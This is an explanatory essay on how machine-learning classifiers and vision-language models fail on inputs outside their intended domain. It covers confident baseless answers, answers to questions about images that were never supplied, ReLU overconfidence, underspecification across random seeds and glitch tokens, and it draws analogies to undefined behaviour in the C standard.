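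A caller can violate a condition only if somebody has stated it, so calling an input "malformed" may blame the caller unfairly. Defenders may answer that the word describes how an input relates to the stated conditions and doesn't accuse anyone of carelessness, just as Python raises the same division-by-zero error whether the zero came from a typing mistake or a faulty sensor. This answer works for a mole app whose manual lists the permitted patients and phones, but a general-purpose language model often has no such list. If a model invents the 1931 bus timetable, it should have rejected the request, but the caller made no error.

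## Failure as a confident answer with no basis in the input

Suppose a user asks a language model for a village's 1931 bus timetable and the model invents one. Engineers who describe this as a confident answer with no basis place the failure in the answer rather than in the request, which was reasonable. An answer is *baseless* if nothing relevant in the input supports it, even if it is correct.

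The definition works best when the question is about something the user supplied, such as a photograph. A diagnosis from a photograph should be based on what the photograph shows, and a researcher can test this by changing the photograph and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. The question "What is the capital of France?" doesn't contain its answer, so any support for "Paris" has to come from the training data, which few users can inspect.

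### Three ways to lack a basis

"No meaningful basis" may mean that no correct answer exists, that the model's answer does not depend on the input, or that it depends on the wrong part of the input.

The cat has no correct label, but the classifier's scores may still depend on details of the picture. For instance, a dark round patch of fur may raise the melanoma score. Speech recognition provides an older example. Language Log's *Knowing when you don't know* (2021) describes playing a French sentence to speech-to-text systems that were set to English. Google's returned "Recovering a pavoni to sell Breezy Novi Community, Catalyst of Celeste." The output partly follows the French sounds ("Celeste" comes from *céleste*), but no English transcription of that sentence would have been correct.

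Every failed upload gives the classifier the same black image, so these patients all receive the same label whatever their diagnosis. A vision-language model has the same fault when it ignores a usable image and answers from the wording of the question.

An answer can also depend on irrelevant features. Suppose the doctors at the three clinics put a ruler next to a mole only when the mole worried them. Most training photographs with a ruler would then show melanomas, and the classifier might learn to respond to rulers. The ruler is evidence of melanoma at those clinics because it reflects a doctor's suspicion. If the classifier is then used at a clinic that measures every mole, it may label a harmless mole as melanoma because of a ruler that no longer indicates suspicion.

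### Ordinary errors and hallucinations

The classifier made an ordinary error when it labelled the pale melanoma "benign". It based the label on the mole's colour and outline, which are relevant but were misleading in this case. A dermatologist might have made the same mistake, and training on more pale melanomas might correct it. More photographs of moles would not give the cat a correct label or add information to the black image. They would help with the ruler only if they removed the correlation between rulers and melanomas in the training data.

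"Hallucination" usually means that a model has stated something false or unsupported, which would cover the invented timetable. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for made-up details within an otherwise valid task, such as an invented citation in an essay or an extra object in the description of a real photograph. The paper contrasts this with a *mirage*, in which a model describes an image that nobody supplied and bases its answer on the description.

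### Whether "melanoma" is false of a cat

The cat's label has the same problem as the sentence "the present King of France is bald." France has no king, and philosophers have long argued about whether the sentence is false.

Bertrand Russell held that it is. In *On Denoting* (1905), he analysed the sentence as a claim that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. With K for "is a present King of France" and B for "is bald", this is

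∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx).

Nothing satisfies K, so the whole claim is false. P. F. Strawson replied in *On Referring* (1950) that someone who uses the sentence does not assert that France has a king but *presupposes* it, or takes it for granted. If the presupposition fails, the speaker has said nothing that could be true or false.

Suppose the label "melanoma" means "the mole in this picture is a melanoma" and "benign" means "the mole in this picture is benign". The photograph of a cat has no mole in it, so both labels are false according to Russell and neither true nor false according to Strawson. On either view, neither label is true, so replacing one with the other would not correct the error.

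The disagreement affects how a developer measures accuracy. Suppose the app receives 90 moles and 10 cats and labels 81 of the moles correctly. On Russell's view, it was right in 81 of 100 cases, or 81%. On Strawson's, only the labels on moles can be true or false, so it was right in 81 of 90 cases, or 90%, and the cats are counted separately. Chow's rule is consistent with Russell's view when it assigns the cat the same loss of 1 as a misdiagnosis. A developer who follows Strawson has to choose a separate loss for a failed presupposition.

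Whether an answer counts as a failure also depends on the names of the classes. Russell noticed that "the present King of France is not bald" has two readings. It can mean that France has a king who is not bald, which is false, or that it is not the case that France has a bald king, which is true. If the developer of a melanoma classifier names the other class "not melanoma", that label is true of a cat on the second reading, so the classifier's answer counts as a success. The name "benign mole" avoids this because it is false of a cat.

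Strawson's view suits the mole app better, because a nurse takes the label to be about her patient's mole, and because counting cat photos separately keeps them from obscuring the rate of misdiagnosis. It doesn't help with the black image, because the mole exists and the label is either true or false.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason why one large family of networks, those that use the ReLU, can produce baseless answers with high confidence. The ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, and many networks apply it after each layer.

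Each ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes its number through. As long as none of them switches, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switches divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions with one such formula in each, so the network is *piecewise linear*.

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it, and because there are finitely many, the ray eventually stays in a single region. From then on, each class score is a straight-line function of α. The gap between the score with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, and since the softmax depends only on differences between scores, the confidence tends to 1.

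Consider a classifier with a single input number x and the scores 2x + 1 and −x. The difference is 3x + 1, so its confidence in the first class is

1 / (1 + exp(−(3x + 1))).

The classifier's predicted probability is 0.73 at x = 0, 0.98 at x = 1, and within about 3 parts in 100 trillion of 1 at x = 10. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be most confident where it had no data, because it extends a straight line beyond that range.

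The theorem has several conditions:

- The network has to be piecewise linear. This covers ReLU networks with the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with pooling.
- Within a region, no two classes may have scores with identical slopes, because neither could then pull ahead of the other. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.
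- The result holds for almost every direction, not all of them, since two scores can tie for the steepest slope.
- The input numbers must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

To see whether the effect matters for images anyway, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. They then moved the scaled values back into the valid pixel range, and the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

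A confidence threshold cannot catch such inputs, because the model is more confident on them than on ordinary inputs. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, only moves the problem to larger inputs. With a constant of 10, the confidence in the example falls to 0.96 at x = 10 but is almost exactly 1 again at x = 100.

Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on some out-of-domain photographs, but scaling an input far enough still restored high confidence. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) added an extra class for out-of-domain inputs. If this class's score were linear like the others, it might fall below them far from the data. They therefore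 computed the score from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights, so that it eventually exceeds every original score.

In the example, the extra score could be x² − 5. At x = 0 and x = 1, this score is too low to change the confidence in the first class much. At x = 10, the three scores are 21, −10 and 95, so the extra class wins, as it does everywhere outside the range from about −2.8 to 3.6. The guarantee covers only distant inputs. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on a collection of foreign images so that it would recognise closer ones too. It may still miss inputs unlike that collection, as the extra class of Li and colleagues missed hamsters.

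Rashid and colleagues also point out that networks with layer normalisation avoid the effect because their scores stay bounded. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. Most language models include this or a similar step, so the theorem is unlikely to explain their confident answers.

### Why predictions can drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported an apparently opposite result in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and reviews by new customers. The more easily a separate classifier could tell the test inputs from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to a single constant.

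That constant was usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, which is the fixed output with the lowest average loss on the training data. For an ordinary classifier, this output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 0.1. If 10% of the training photographs in the mole example were melanomas, the output would be 0.1 for melanoma and 0.9 for benign.

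Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the features. Each layer multiplies its features by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training makes the weights respond strongly to combinations of features that occur in the training data. The features of a foreign input partly lie in other directions, so the products are smaller and shrink further with each layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

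Suppose the biases of the mole classifier contribute −2.2 to the difference between the melanoma and benign scores. If the features add nothing, the probability of melanoma is 0.10, which is melanoma's share of the training data. The features of a clear melanoma add 5.2, which raises the difference to 3 and the probability to 0.95. If a cat's features add only a tenth as much, 0.52, the difference is −1.68 and the probability of melanoma is 0.16.

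Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to mislead a network, its features grew and its predictions moved away from the constant. Another network, which estimated people's ages, gave predictions closer to the constant on blurred faces, but it predicted increasingly high ages when random specks covered the faces. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, its predictions depended on an irrelevant feature, like those of the classifier that responds to rulers.

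A developer can use the drift to make a network's decisions more cautious. Kang and colleagues set a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained a network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. The best constant prediction of the rewards is therefore −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions drift towards these values will abstain. In their tests, the network abstained more often as the images became noisier, and increasingly outperformed an ordinary classifier, which never abstained. The rewards also fit Chow's rule, since a label with probability p earns 5p − 4 on average, which beats abstaining when p is above 0.8.

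### How both results can hold

Hein and colleagues describe what happens when the numbers in an input grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues describe unfamiliar inputs with numbers of ordinary size. A single network can show both effects. The cat's features contributed 0.52 to the mole classifier's score difference, which left the output close to the constant guess. If we multiply every pixel value by 100 and the features grow in proportion, the contribution becomes 52 and the probability of melanoma is almost exactly 1. However, the result is no longer a valid image, so a working camera could not have produced it.

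In Hein and colleagues' tests on unscaled images, confidence fell only a small part of the way toward the constant guess's 0.1. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on familiar photographs, 0.83 on noise and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers.

An output that has reached the constant guess has no basis in the input, because it would be the same for any other such input. It usually isn't confident, but it can be if the classifier was trained mostly on one class. Given the cat, the mole classifier would return "benign" with a confidence of 0.84, rising towards 0.90 as the features shrink further. It can return 0.90 either because the photograph shows a clearly harmless mole or because the network has extracted nothing from the photograph and its output matches the share of benign moles in its training data.

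### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues tested whether vision-language models would answer questions about images that were not supplied. They wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, including "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged the responses, and a response counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

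All the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The makers' own chat apps produced fewer mirages than the models accessed directly, except when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

The answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked in the same words what tissue a slide showed, but neither received a slide. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, so the difference between their answers came from the models.

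In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a photograph of a skin mole, again without supplying an image. They repeated each request with 200 random seeds, which are numbers that control the randomness in a model's output. "Normal" was among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common overall. The most frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The test covered only one model, and the prompt stated that there was one attachment, so the results show what happens when a model is told it has an image that never arrived. This could occur when an app's upload fails without an error message.

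Asadi and colleagues also gave four of the models six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. Lucky guessing, which gets half of yes/no questions right, explains only part of this. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 66% with them, while guessing would give 20%.

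The wording of the questions evidently contains clues to the answers. To measure how much these clues help, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On a held-out test, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its answers depended on the input, but only on patterns in the questions.

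When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without telling it. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it proceeds as if an image were present, and that this mode picks up hidden patterns that open guessing misses. They call this explanation inferential. They tried only one model and one wording of the instruction, so the wording may have contributed to the drop.

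*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including the later Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. It paired each question with the right image, an unrelated image from the same field, an unrelated image from another field and a black image. When the image was wrong or black, the models still answered in 76% to 100% of cases. These answers made up 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, because a quarter of the cases had the right image. The problem therefore persisted in the later models, although the more capable ones did better when the prompt first asked them to classify the image.

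### Whether mirages are one failure or two

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that mirages are two different failures with similar outputs. In *textual bias*, the model answers from the wording of the question without using visual information. In *spurious images*, the model forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that.

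Researchers looked for evidence of this failure in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, while the models answered questions with the image present. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing. They then trained simple linear probes to tell the two kinds apart. On matched pairs of reworded questions, the probes were 72% to 75% accurate for radiology questions and 57% to 68% accurate for two benchmarks with longer, more informative questions.

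Ben-Levi and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a benchmark contains one kind of failure or two. They reason that radiology questions are short and contain little information, so mirages about them must come from spurious images, and the probe has only one pattern to learn. The other benchmarks mix both failures, which makes the pattern harder to learn. In support, they found that the wording of radiology questions lowered the Ovis model's probability of the correct answer on average, while the wording in the other benchmarks raised it.

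The evidence for separating textual bias from spurious images is indirect. Differences in accuracy between benchmarks can have many causes, and probe accuracy did not improve when Ben-Levi and colleagues trained separate probes on questions that seem to need an image and questions that don't. Their most accurate kind of probe, at up to 98%, used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image. But a response counts as mirage-like if it hardly changes when the image is removed, so a small difference in activations may largely reflect how the responses were labelled. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the division a hypothesis still to be tested by altering the activations. If the hypothesis is right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove clues would reduce textual bias but not spurious images.

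### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the loss that training minimises. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. The two models' average losses differ by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V provides about the answer A once the question Q is known.

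For a set of yes/no questions with equally common answers, the image can provide at most 1 bit of information about each answer. If the wording of each question already makes one answer 90% likely, the image can provide at most about 0.47 bits. A model therefore loses less by ignoring the image when the wording makes the answers more predictable.

Standard training data also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so training doesn't determine how the model responds to such questions. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model answers as if it had filled in the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect medical images because the images show something noteworthy, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses leaned towards disease.

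They tested this account by adding the missing cases to the training. They first trained the models to match questions with the right images. They then trained on each question four times, once with its image and three times with a blank or wrong image, for which the correct response was to decline. Across 15 versions of ten models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages were on wrong images from the right field. As a side effect, one model trained with four different seeds declined 3.5–25% of valid images.

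### Baseless answers that are correct

A classifier that returns "benign" for every black image is usually right, but even its correct answers count as failures because patients with melanomas receive the same label and nothing in the output identifies them. Its accuracy over all patients would be high, but would be a poor measure of whether it can help any one of them.

A better objection from defenders of the models is that the question is also part of the input. If a question describes a 60-year-old smoker who is coughing blood, a doctor could reasonably suspect lung cancer before looking at the X-ray. A model that reaches the same conclusion from the text has a basis for it. But if the X-ray is missing, the model has no basis for saying that it shows a mass in the left lung, and a benchmark that scores only the diagnosis will miss this error. Asadi and colleagues accept that text can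 support an answer, but they argue that a model should still ask for the missing image, since the user asked about the image.

### Confident answers as a matter of degree

No single probability counts as confident for every classifier. A probability of 0.5 is the lowest possible confidence for a two-class classifier but fairly high for one with a thousand classes. With language models, whether an answer counts as confident depends on its wording. Under the definition of Asadi and colleagues, a response that invents a mole is a mirage if it sounds certain but not if it adds "assuming the photograph is clear", even though the mole has no basis in the input in either case.

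A developer who reports only *confident* baseless answers could lower the count by training the model to hedge, even if its answers still had nothing to do with the image. Measuring separately whether an answer is based on the image and how confident it is would be more informative. Hedging has some value because it may prompt the user to check the answer, but only if the model hedges less when its answers do have a basis.

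### Measuring basis by changing the input

A single response does not show whether it has a basis, because a description of a real mole and a description of an imaginary one can be identical. To find out, a researcher has to change the input and see whether the answer changes. Ahmed and colleagues turn this into a measure of *grounding*. They keep the question Q, replace the image V with another image V′ that could have accompanied the same question, and compute

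G = E[KL(p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′))].

Here p is the model's distribution over answers, E is the average over questions and images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence is 0 if the model assigns melanoma a probability of 0.95 for both photographs, and about 2.0 if it assigns 0.95 for one and 0.10 for the other. G is 0 only if the image never affects the answer.

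Two photographs of harmless moles should produce nearly the same answer, so a low value for one pair of images is not in itself a fault. The informative replacement is an image with a different correct answer.

A high G is not enough either. The classifier that responds to rulers will change its answer when a photograph with a ruler replaces one without, so G will be well above 0. To expose the problem, the researcher has to edit out the ruler and leave the mole unchanged. This requires guessing which feature is responsible, and the answer could instead change because the edited photograph may be unlike anything in the training data.

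Such an experiment is unnecessary for the cat picture and wouldn't help. The classifier's answer could respond to every change in the cat's fur and still be wrong, because the list of labels doesn't include cats. To detect this failure, someone has to know what the picture shows and which labels are on the list.

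## Failure as undefined behaviour

Engineers who call an out-of-domain failure undefined behaviour start from what the developer promised. If the mole app's manual covers only photographs of moles, the developer promised nothing about photographs of cats. Given a cat, the app could answer "melanoma" or "benign", show an error message, or crash, and each would be equally consistent with the manual. A nurse who acts on any of these results is relying on something the developer never promised. The C standard defines "undefined behaviour" precisely.

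### What the C standard leaves open

The current C standard, C23, calls behaviour undefined when it results from erroneous data or from faulty or nonportable code, and "imposes no requirements" on it. Svoboda reports that a note to the definition lists some possible outcomes: the program may carry on with unpredictable results, do something that the compiler's makers have documented, or stop.

Behaviour that a standard does not mention is as undefined as behaviour it explicitly excludes, because the standard imposes no requirements on either (Keaton 2018, *Implicit Undefined Behavior in C*). For example, before 2011 the C standard did not cover the remainder when the smallest representable integer is divided by −1. With 32-bit integers, the quotient would be 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest value that fits. The remainder is 0, but C experts considered the operation undefined, and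 the 2011 edition made this explicit.

Two other terms in the standard leave less open:

| Term | What the standard requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | nothing | dividing an integer by zero |
| Unspecified | one of two or more permitted results, but not a particular one | the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments |
| Implementation-defined | one of the permitted results, which the compiler's makers choose and document | shifting the bits of a negative number to the right |

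Shifting the bits of −8 one place to the right is an example of what ISO (2005) calls *implementation-defined behavior*. A compiler that copies the leftmost bit gives −4, and one that fills the gap with a 0 gives 2,147,483,644. A programmer can look up which result to expect. With unspecified behaviour, the result may not be documented, but a careful programmer can write code that works with every permitted result. Programmers can't rely on either approach when behaviour is undefined.

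### How a compiler deletes a safety check

Suppose x is a signed 32-bit integer, and a programmer wants to add 1 to it without going past the largest value, 2,147,483,647. On most processors, adding 1 to that value wraps round to −2,147,483,648. It therefore seems safe to write

`if (x + 1 > x) { x++; }`

and expect the test to fail when x is at its maximum.

Svoboda uses this code as an example of a common bug. If x is below the largest signed integer, x + 1 > x is true. If x is at the maximum, x + 1 overflows, which is undefined, so the standard permits any behaviour, including that of a program in which the test came out true. A compiler can therefore treat the test as true in both cases. Many compilers remove the test to save a comparison and keep only `x++`, so the program no longer guards against overflow. Comparing x with the maximum before adding avoids the problem, because that comparison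 never overflows.

Compilers often make such deletions only at high optimisation settings, and programmers usually develop and debug at low ones. The check can then work throughout development but be missing from the version users receive.

C23, however, stops constraining a program's behaviour only when the program reaches the undefined operation, so any earlier visible effect, such as a printed warning, must still occur.

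### Why the committee leaves cases undefined

Suppose a program reserves memory for an array of five numbers, in positions 0 to 4, and then stores a zero at position x, where x is 42. The language could require the program to report an error, stop, or enlarge the array. Svoboda explains that for any of these, the program would have to keep track of the size of every array and check x at every access. C is meant to be fast and simple, so the standard doesn't require the check. Without the check, the program cannot detect the error, so the standard cannot sensibly require a particular response.

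The C FAQ likewise argues that defining unreasonable cases would force every correct program to carry extra code. By leaving those cases undefined, the committee leaves the checking to the programmer, who may already know that x is between 0 and 4 and can add a test if unsure. Svoboda describes this as an implicit contract, in which a programmer who stores a number at position x without a test vouches that x is in range. The ANSI C Rationale, a commentary on the standard, similarly calls a standard "a treaty between implementor and programmer", where the implementor is the compiler writer.

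### The argument applied to trained models

The corresponding argument for a trained model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fits the weights to examples from the training distribution, and validation measures accuracy on held-out examples from the same source.
2. Validation therefore supports a promise about inputs from that source, but not about any others.
3. The developer makes no further promise.
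4. So no output for an input from elsewhere breaks a promise.

The first premise describes ordinary practice. According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), the designers of almost all learning algorithms assumed that inputs in use would come from the same distribution as the training data. The paper also says that no process verifies inputs before the model receives them.

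D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, express the second premise as a contract in which validation gives a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), a model that relies on a misleading cue can do "arbitrarily poorly" on out-of-distribution data, depending on how well the cue still predicts the answer there. The model's validation score gives no lower bound on its accuracy on such data.

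Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the idea of a contract earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They compare machine-learning systems with ordinary software components, which ideally satisfy a well-defined contract. They write that most learned systems have only an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which they need to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical. This condition is hard to check and rarely holds.

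Amodei and colleagues treat the weakness of the contract as a fault to repair, not as an excuse for developers when a model fails outside the training distribution. They want systems that often perform well on a new distribution and can detect when they are performing badly. One of their suggestions is to find a promise that relies on fewer assumptions. Suppose y is always 2x plus noise that averages zero at every x. The weight 2 then gives the lowest average squared error whether x lies between 0 and 1 or between 10 and 20. A developer who knows this can promise that 2 will remain the best weight for any distribution of x, as long as the relation between x and y stays the same. But the developer may be wrong about the relation, which is hard to test after deployment because the true values of y are usually missing.

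Another suggestion is to limit systems that act to behaviour from which a known cautious strategy can always reach a safe state. A car satisfies this kind of contract if it always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. The contract still depends on the car's brakes working and its estimate of that distance being right, but it doesn't require fog to resemble any fog in the training data.

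A developer can also write down the original condition and specify what happens when an input violates it. *MLGuard* (2023) gives a sample contract for a model that detects seizures. The contract requires incoming data to match the expected distribution, uses a trained detector to check this, and lets the developer choose whether a mismatch logs a warning or raises an error. This defines the response to a detected mismatch, but the detector can still miss some.

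### Whether the developer promised more

The third premise, that the developer promises nothing beyond the training distribution, is often false. A developer whose manual allows any smartphone has promised that the classifier will work on photographs from phones released after training, although validation doesn't support that promise. If the classifier does poorly on those photographs, the developer has broken the promise.

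In the contract argument, the boundary is the training distribution, but a developer's promise covers the intended domain. For a new phone, the argument shows that the developer was rash to make the promise, but the developer still made it. The sixteen-year-old's mole is the opposite case, because validation may show that the model is accurate for teenagers, but the manual excludes them, so the result is undefined.

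The second premise is also weaker than it may seem, because it concerns an average. If the developer promises 95% accuracy on adults' moles, the developer can keep that promise even if the classifier gets 50 out of 1,000 wrong. The pale melanoma labelled "benign" may be one of the 50, so an error can be harmful without breaking any promise, even inside the intended domain. The patient's hospital can still hold the developer to the figure for moles as a group, whereas the developer promised no figure for cats.

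C gives programmers a much stronger guarantee than this, because the standard and the platform together determine what a program does as long as it avoids undefined behaviour. A patient who follows every instruction in the manual still gets only a likely answer.

### How training can leave an answer undecided

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

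Suppose the mole classifier uses only two features, darkness and raggedness of outline, each recorded as +1 or −1. Every melanoma in the training data is dark and ragged (+1, +1), and every benign mole is pale and smooth (−1, −1). The melanoma score exceeds the benign score by

w₁ × darkness + w₂ × raggedness,

and the classifier answers "melanoma" if the result is positive. For the training examples, only the sum w₁ + w₂ matters. If the sum is 6, the classifier labels them all correctly with a confidence of 0.998, however the 6 is divided between the weights.

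Training usually starts from small random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error. The two features always have the same value in this data, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₂ − w₁ stays at its starting value.

Suppose a new phone brightens its photographs, so that a ragged melanoma looks pale and is encoded as (−1, +1). The formula then gives w₂ − w₁. If the weights started at 0.1 and 0.5, they end at 2.8 and 3.2, a difference of 0.4, and the classifier outputs "melanoma" with a confidence of 0.60. If they started at 0.5 and 0.1, it outputs "benign" with the same confidence. Both versions have perfect accuracy on the original phones. Their outputs for the new phone depend on the random starting weights, because training did not change the difference between them.

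### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet images, heavily altered versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of images of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

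| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary ImageNet | 0.759 | 0.001 |
| pixelated | 0.197 | 0.024 |
| changed contrast | 0.091 | 0.008 |
| motion blur | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| changed brightness | 0.607 | 0.003 |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 | 0.002 |

The networks have almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but the standard deviation is more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. If the results follow a bell curve, most of the networks score between about 15% and 25% on pixelated images, so one network may get two thirds more images right than another. Luck in the choice of images can't explain this spread, because with 50,000 images and an accuracy near 20%, it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points.

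A developer could not have found the better networks by validation either, because accuracy on ordinary images was at best weakly related to accuracy on the altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues could not rule out that the two were unrelated.

These figures also count against a strong reading of "undefined". Brightness lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and by nearly the same amount in every network. Accuracy was much lower on ObjectNet, but again varied little between networks. Individual answers were less stable. On average, two networks gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since networks that are wrong three times out of four can be wrong in many different ways. But a patient receives a single answer, so stable average accuracy is of little help to them if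 that answer would change with the seed.

Larger models had the problem too. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BiT, a bigger network pretrained on far more images, 30 times from the same starting weights. Its average accuracy was higher than ResNet-50's on every test. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 30 copies was only 0.008 on pixelated images but 0.019 on images with changed contrast, more than double that of ResNet-50.

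Their medical experiments are closer to the mole app. They trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The AUROC, the probability that a model scores a diseased eye above a healthy one, varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). On each of the four familiar cameras, two of the copies had almost the same relation between confidence and actual disease, but on the new camera their relations clearly differed. A doctor who had learned from one copy what a score of 0.8 means could misread the same score from the other.

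D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, and compared their accuracy across six standard categories of skin colour. For one fairly dark category, type IV, accuracy varied between copies by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). They call this result exploratory, and chance could explain the variation in the other categories they examined. If the effect is real, it occurred inside the training distribution, since type IV made up almost a fifth of the ordinary test set. A guarantee of average accuracy leaves the model's accuracy for each group of patients unspecified.

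For language, they used BERT, an early language model with 340 million weights. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a test of how similar two sentences are, all the resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. In sentences such as "a doctor is walking", one model's associations followed US employment statistics much more closely than another's. The experiment is evidence that seeds can matter in this way, but because BERT is tiny by current standards, it doesn't show how much they matter in a present-day chatbot.

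### What agreement between seeds can show

If a model's answer for an input changes with the random seed, the training data and method did not determine that answer. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) builds this into its definition of "in-distribution". In its example, a system recognises runways from an approaching aircraft. A picture with an eagle in it could not have come from training data without eagles, but people still expect a good prediction. The definition therefore depends on the whole training setup. It excludes inputs that only one exact set of weights would handle well, and so rules out lucky successes, which Guérin and colleagues' model scope includes.

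Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every copy may have learned the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink that doctors draw round suspicious spots. A new seed would probably produce the same fault, which they call *structural*. Likewise, ten copies of the mole classifier may all respond to rulers, and a developer who sees their answers agree may wrongly conclude that the answers are sound.

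### Glitch tokens and uninitialised memory

In the two-feature example, an answer came from numbers left over from before training. Something similar can happen with *glitch tokens*, entries in a language model's vocabulary that almost never appear in its training text and can trigger erratic output.

A language model first looks up each token in a table with a row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. The rows start out random, and when a token occurs in the training text, training adjusts its row so that later layers can use it. Developers generally build the vocabulary before training, from strings that are common in some sample of text. Suppose the sample includes a forum where one user has posted thousands of times, and the username gets its own vocabulary entry. If the developer then leaves the forum out of the training text, training never adjusts the row to reflect how people use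 the name. When someone later types the name, the model feeds a nearly arbitrary row into layers that have only worked with adjusted ones.

The counterpart in C is a program that reads a variable before storing anything in it. The standard leaves the result undefined. In practice, the program usually gets whatever is in that memory, according to ISO WG14's *Educational Undefined Behavior Technical Report*, an earlier version of the paper by Svoboda. In both cases, the lookup works normally and returns numbers in the right format, and the fault is that nobody stored anything meaningful there.

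The match is close but not perfect, because the random row stays the same after training, so a glitch token has the same starting numbers every time, while leftover memory may change from one run to the next. Training can also alter the row indirectly. Some models use the same table to score possible next tokens, and training lowers the scores of tokens that don't occur. The row then reflects the token's absence from the training text, but may still contain no information about how people use it.

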